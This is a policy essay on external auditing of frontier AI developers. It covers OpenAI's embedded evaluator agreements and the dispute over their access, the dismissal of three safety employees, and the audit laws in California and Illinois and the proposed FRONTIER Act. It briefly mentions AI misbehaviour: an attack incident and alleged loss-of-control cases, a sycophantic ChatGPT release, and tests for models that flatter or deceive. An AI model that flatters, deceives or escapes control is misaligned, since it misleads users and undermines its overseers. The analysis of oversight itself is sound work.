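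According to thezvi, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it believed it could be more valuable without the sale. Neither the approach nor the price is confirmed. If the report is accurate, Goodfire gave up a great deal of money to stay independent, which counts in its favour. But an evaluator's owners would still have reason to stay on good terms with a company that might make another offer.

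### The argument over employee-like access

Critics quickly compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and argued that such conversations show evaluators what they have overlooked. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

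In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can approve many of the individual assessors and sets different terms for each organisation. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but Transluce agrees with the article's central point about access. Transluce says in its announcement that the access it received is not comparable to employee-level or employee-like access.

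METR had asked for more in October, in a proposal for assessing unreleased models. Ideally, it wanted evaluators to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than this proposal, which called for a broad survey of misbehaviour. Studying the largest run is a reasonable start, but dangerous behaviour may have occurred elsewhere, and METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI the same week, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

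thezvi points out a gap in what the four assessments cover, since none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's present assignment illustrates why this matters. It can judge whether a test would reveal that a model flatters or deceives people, but its pilot does not extend to how OpenAI uses the result. When OpenAI released the sycophantic version of ChatGPT in 2025, it had heard doubts from some testers and went ahead. A second assessment, planned for early 2027, is meant to include information on how test results affect release decisions.

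In its defence, OpenAI says that its embedded assessments are pilots and that nobody has yet set standards for them. A spokeswoman said the company expected to deepen the relationships and share what it learned. Lama Ahmad, who works on OpenAI's assurance programme and led its 2024 paper on external red-teaming, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their relevance to important safety claims.

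A six-week review of alignment tests doesn't require access to every employee's messages, and unlimited access would increase the risk of leaks. No law forced OpenAI to admit any of these organisations. The agreements also provide much more time than the Hugging Face investigation did. If all six members of Apollo's team work full time for four months, they will spend about 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the three investigators in the summer. Those investigators were first given only two days, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

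But OpenAI's narrow access is better suited to checking specific claims than to finding harms that nobody had listed, although the company says it wants assessors to uncover failures it had not anticipated. An employee who notices something odd can follow it from a chat message to a colleague to a piece of code, while an assessor with an agreed scope has to ask permission for each step outside it.

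OpenAI's agreements do not satisfy Altman's pledge of 12 September, though thezvi thinks they plausibly satisfy the White House accord, which OpenAI cited when it announced them. OpenAI could clear this up by saying whether it still aims to provide employee-like access and by when it expects to do so.

### Three dismissed employees

OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, which made critics more suspicious of its intentions. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators.

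thezvi describes the ostensible reason for the dismissals as inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety, and leaves open whether they were justified. They may have been. An embedded evaluation requires staff to respect the agreed limits on what outsiders see, and a developer that could not enforce those limits would probably admit fewer outsiders. Believing that more openness would make AI safer does not entitle an employee to ignore the limits. But sharing information was also part of the job of anyone who worked with the investigators. A fair judgment would depend on what the three disclosed, to whom, and what OpenAI had authorised them to discuss.

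All three regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. Korbak argued that embedded auditing will work only if auditors get employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Both men saw OpenAI's dealings with evaluators from the inside, but people who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly.

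Even justified dismissals could discourage other employees from helping evaluators. Someone on the approved list gains little by volunteering an awkward fact, and now knows that colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over what they had shared. The safest course is to answer only the question asked. Evaluators would struggle to notice this, because a cautious answer looks much like one from someone with nothing to add.

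The open letter does not deal with this problem directly. It asks for candid conversations with staff, but its protection from retaliation covers only the evaluators, not the employees who talk to them. OpenAI could reduce the danger by publishing rules on what staff may tell an evaluator and promising not to retaliate against anyone who follows them. It could also let employees speak to evaluators confidentially about safety, with the board's committee handling any dispute about secrets.

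### The first reports

Transluce's six weeks begin in early December, so its report is unlikely to appear before mid-January 2027. Apollo's four months would run until mid-March if they began the day OpenAI announced the agreements. Until these reports appear, the published terms are better evidence about the assessors' freedom than about the safety of OpenAI's models.

The timing is also awkward for Transluce, which may be writing its first report while it negotiates the terms of the second assessment. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out that assessment over about eight weeks, with broader access, but have not finalised the details. Signing both agreements before the first assessment began would have avoided this overlap.

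## Laws that create a market for AI audits

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their embedded evaluators and agreed on the terms of access with them. A law can set some of those terms in advance. In 2026 California and Illinois passed laws on AI auditing, and members of Congress introduced a bill that would go further. All three measures rely on private auditors and let the audited company choose and pay them.

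### The idea of a regulatory market

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed what they called regulatory markets. Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, promotes a similar plan. Scholl describes the plan and argues against it in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Under the plan, the government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether developers reach it. A developer that opts in hires an IVO and gains some protection from lawsuits. An IVO can lose its licence if its clients fall short of the government's standard.

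In Hadfield and Clark's version, the private regulator can also penalise a developer. Scholl notes that Fathom's plan leaves out this power, so an IVO's only serious sanction is to withdraw certification, which would also end the IVO's income from that developer.

Supporters argue that officials know too little about AI, and learn too slowly, to write detailed technical rules. A Fathom writer complains in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that oversight relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, likes licensing because methods can change without a new law. Supporters also expect competition to help, with each IVO trying to measure safety better than its rivals. But the IVOs' customers are the developers, so competition pushes IVOs to get better at what developers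 want.

### California regulates auditors but requires no audits

Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, which gave developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm from any AI model that a designated private body had certified. By May, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill offered only a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the person suing could try to disprove.

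Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version in September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not settle the case. Nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or sell AI in California.

Weakening the legal protection probably made audits more honest but less common. With full immunity, a lenient certificate would have protected a developer as well as a strict one, so developers would have had good reason to look for the most lenient IVO. Now the other side in a lawsuit can argue that the audit was poor, but developers also have less reason to buy an audit.

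The state's Government Operations Agency will designate the IVOs. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and these must take account of conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it does not have to publish its audits.

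A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. The definition in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes only audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so red-teaming that a developer orders for its own purposes may not be covered.

AB 1405 has stricter rules on auditors working for the companies they audit than the AEF-1 checklist that METR uses. A person working on an audit cannot negotiate for a job with the company under audit. Auditors also cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a major role at the company in what is being audited. If these rules had applied to METR's assessment of Anthropic, the evaluator who was discussing a job there would have had to stop the talks or leave the project. An earlier draft also barred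 auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law does not, so an auditor can start negotiating as soon as her work on the audit ends.

The auditor must describe anything within the agreed scope that she did not assess and any important gaps in her access. These disclosures would help a reader judge a clean report, but the law requires her to give the report only to the company. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose her registration, after a chance to correct the problem, and the agency can refer her to the attorney general. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's standards instead.

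Newsom soon ordered the state to move faster. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by December 2027.

### Illinois requires an audit every year

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement takes effect in January 2028 and applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

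The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the developer has done so and assesses its internal controls. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the findings.

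Auditors get a legal right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. This improves on voluntary access, but the developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. This avoids one of the main gaps in New York's hiring law, under which employers could pay for an audit and then keep it private. The developer makes the redactions, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets and public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as those reasons allow. The state also receives the redacted copy.

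A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue at which the law begins to apply and a much smaller share of the leading companies' revenue, so bad publicity may worry those companies more than the penalty.

The larger weakness is that developers write most of the standard themselves. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the developer identifies dangerous abilities and who checks its safeguards, but it lets the developer set the thresholds. A company that promises to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons breaks the law if it skips a test, so it would be easier to get a clean audit by promising only to consider such tests, since that promise is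 very hard to break.

The law also covers only catastrophes. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A chatbot that gradually isolated a million users from other people would not meet that definition. Auditors could still examine such harms, but the developer would have no legal reason to pay them to do so.

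### The FRONTIER Act asks whether the safeguards are good enough

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

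The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two levels of checking. Large developers would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire a licensed IVO to assess them continuously and report at least every six months.

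An IVO's task would be much harder than checking whether a developer had followed its own rules. It would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1%. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If another IVO puts the chance at 6%, the expected loss is $60 billion and the model fails. Nobody can measure such a probability precisely, so an IVO that wanted to please its client would have plenty of room to choose a low estimate.

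The bill has some protection against this. The IVO would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress a bad one. The IVO would also have to disclose any important limit on its access. To get a licence, it would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval.

The department must revoke an IVO's licence if models that the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO can keep its licence by proving that it reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy, and that the developer was at fault for not carrying it out. A candid report therefore protects the IVO, but the clause may also encourage IVOs to list every conceivable weakness, which would make it harder for officials to see which ones matter.

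| | California | Illinois | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to have an audit | None | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly, plus continuous assessment of very large developers |
| Payer | The company under audit | The developer | The developer |
| Independence | No fee tied to results, limits on job moves | No shared financial interests, no fee tied to results | The same for yearly audits, and IVOs must be independent of the industry |
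| Publication | No duty to publish audits | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | The same for yearly audits, while IVO reports go to the government and the developer |
| Main penalty | Auditor loses its designation or registration | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the yearly audit rules |

Because the federal bill's penalty accrues daily, a developer that went a year without the required audit could owe up to $365 million. In Illinois, it could owe no more than $1 million for a first violation.

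Developers of general-purpose AI can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the riskiest models agree to use independent outside evaluators, whom they appoint themselves. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed such an evaluation, or if it searches and cannot find a qualified evaluator. A shortage of evaluators therefore weakens the commitment.

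### Would AI auditors behave like credit-rating agencies?

Scholl expects competing IVOs to behave as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans together and paid an agency to rate the result. An agency that refused the top rating risked losing the bank to a more lenient competitor, while any punishment for an inflated rating was years away and unlikely to threaten the agency's survival. He predicts that IVOs will do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and price.

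The delay alone can greatly weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, a penalty of just over $4 million was enough to deter an auditor with a 5% chance of being caught. If the penalty comes ten years later, and the auditor values money a year from now at 10% less than money today, the penalty has to exceed about $11.5 million (4 / 0.9¹⁰) to deter the same auditor.

Gujarat's pollution auditors, whom factories chose and paid, often reported falsely. The accounting firms that Reynolds and Francis studied did not favour their biggest clients, but they faced expensive lawsuits. AI auditors may not face such lawsuits. A June 2026 draft of the federal framework offered IVOs protection from liability, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. That protection would remove one of the main reasons to think AI auditors might behave like those accountants.

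AI audits differ from credit ratings in ways that could make leniency more or less tempting. An audit under the Illinois law produces a written account of what the developer did, which is harder to shop for than the triple-A rating a bank needed. The FRONTIER Act's judgment of adequacy is closer to a grade. Investors eventually see how many highly rated bonds default, but AI catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO could work for years before there was evidence of its leniency.

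Companies that buy AI systems may not push for strict audits, because most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Scholl points out that people who buy a building do want strict fire codes, because they don't want it to burn down.

### Whether a licence prevents rubber-stamping

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, answers that government licensing prevents rubber-stamping, because an IVO that approves unsafe models can lose its whole business. He also argues that verification by IVOs would "insulate the facts" from political decisions about what to do with them. Scholl doubts this, noting that good evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics.

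The threat to an IVO's licence is stronger when it has many clients. Suppose that an IVO has n equally valuable clients and will lose one of them if it reports a serious fault. If it hides the fault, it keeps that client but has a probability q of losing its licence, and with it all n clients. Honesty pays when

q × n > 1

With ten clients, a 10% chance of losing the licence is enough to make the IVO indifferent between reporting the fault and hiding it. With two, the chance has to be 50%, and an IVO with one client has no financial reason to report the fault. So few companies build the most advanced models that many IVOs would have only one or two such clients. Work for smaller developers would strengthen the incentive to report, as would a client that was unlikely to leave after a bad report.

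The government also has to be willing to revoke the licence. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying big accounting firms because so few would remain, and a firm that audited FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, was fined only $745,000. If only three IVOs could assess the largest developers, revoking one licence would leave two, and officials might settle for a warning. Smaller penalties, such as a one-year ban on taking new clients, would be easier to impose.

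Freedman's argument therefore depends on how often officials discover bad audits. They could recheck a random sample of audits, as the engineers did in Gujarat, or give IVOs models with planted faults. The FRONTIER Act requires revocation when an IVO's models prove inadequately protected, but this will do little to make this year's reports honest if officials wait for a disaster to reveal the problem.

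Legal requirements also affect how seriously companies take audits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, thinks strong requirements can prevent testing done for show. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that organisations often do the least they can when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Both can be right, since a legal duty gets reluctant companies to buy an audit but officials still have to check whether it was any good.

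### Assurance levels and checks on auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a way to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. They define four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system. They recommend it as a starting point for all advanced AI.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at the whole organisation. They recommend it as the next goal for the leading developers.
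- AAL-3 takes still less on trust, and is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

A label like this would help because two clean reports can look alike but mean very different things. One auditor may have read safety records that the company selected, while another searched the company's systems herself. The levels describe how an audit was done, but nobody has measured how many faults an audit at each level would catch. Tests with planted faults could begin to measure this.

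Brundage and colleagues also want broader audits than the new laws require, covering emergent social problems such as addiction to AI as well as misuse. They want findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them stop being true, since a change to a model can make a conclusion misleading within days. The yearly report in Illinois could therefore be out of date for most of the year.

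To protect independence, they recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accountants of US public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Such a body could run the random rechecks that Freedman's argument depends on.

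### What California's experts recommended

On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations from four experts, including Hadfield. The experts want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under their recommendations, the state could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. If lawmakers agreed, California would go from regulating voluntary audits to making audits mandatory.

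CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts propose licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those that lack independence or technical skill. They also suggest that California consider having officials assign evaluations, so that companies no longer choose their auditors. Rif Saurous of METR, which takes no fees, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

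Scholl objects that assigning auditors at random would destroy the competition that is meant to improve their methods. That would happen if every licensed auditor got the same amount of work regardless of quality. But officials could assign more work to auditors that found more planted faults, or whose reports held up better when rechecked. Auditors would still compete, but to satisfy the regulator. They would probably specialise in the kinds of fault the regulator knew how to plant, so some of the work should go to open-ended investigations that are not scored by such tests.

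Another recommendation is a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service, rather than to auditing. Taxing audit fees is an odd choice if the state wants thorough audits, because the surcharge rises with the fee. At 10%, a developer that chose a $2 million audit over a $500,000 one would pay an extra $150,000. A charge based on the developer's revenue or computing power would raise money without making the better audit more expensive.

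### Pooled and public money

Like Anthropic, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool. The Illinois law already makes each large developer pay a share of the cost of administering it. Lawmakers could easily collect money for the pool by adding the cost of audits to that charge.

Pooling audit fees would achieve little if each developer still picked its evaluator, as Duflo and colleagues argued about Gujarat. The state would also have to assign evaluators and pay them enough to do careful work.

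Governments can do the testing themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are public bodies, so they don't lose fees if a developer dislikes a report. But where developers give access voluntarily, a public tester has to keep their goodwill, as METR does. Its government may also want a domestic AI industry to grow, or may cut its budget.

Public testers would be especially useful for checking private auditors. A small government team could not continuously assess every large developer, but it could repeat a few tests from each IVO's report if it had a legal right to access the same model versions and records. Repeating these tests would cost much less than doing all the audits, and would give officials evidence they could use to revoke a licence.

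California could combine compulsory testing with state assignment if it adopted the experts' suggestions. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Newsom is about to leave office, so the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign such a bill.
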